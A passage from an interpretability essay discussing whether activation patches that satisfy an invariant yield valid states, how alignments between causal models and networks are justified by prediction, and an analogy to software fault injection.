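But the activation at the site can still satisfy its invariant. In the small network, suppose the two inputs in the second pair are equal and we copy (1, 0) into a₃ and a₄. These neurons now misrepresent the inputs, but the four hidden neurons together satisfy the invariant, and the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. The hidden layer conflicts with the inputs, but the later layers don't use the inputs directly. In a transformer, later layers may still have access to the earlier information, so the invariant would have to cover more than one site.

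Geiger, Harding and Icard also doubt that one restriction on maps will suit every purpose. They accept that even the unrestricted maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem establish implementation in a minimal sense, because such maps guarantee that someone could in principle control the network through the algorithm's variables. They expect more of a good explanation, mainly that it predict behaviour on new inputs. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task. Such predictions test an alignment without deciding which patched activations are valid. Successful predictions are good evidence that the variables matter, but they don't show that every patch along the same directions has the meaning we assign to it.

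Engineers also learn from invalid states through fault injection. They corrupt a program's memory to see whether the program detects the error, recovers, or passes a wrong answer to other programs. Researchers can use patches in the same way to see how a network responds to damage, and such a test could usefully reveal a hidden pathway. But an engineer who flips a bit in the array set's count doesn't conclude that the resulting object represents a new set. The engineer has to know which states are valid to recognise the result as a fault.
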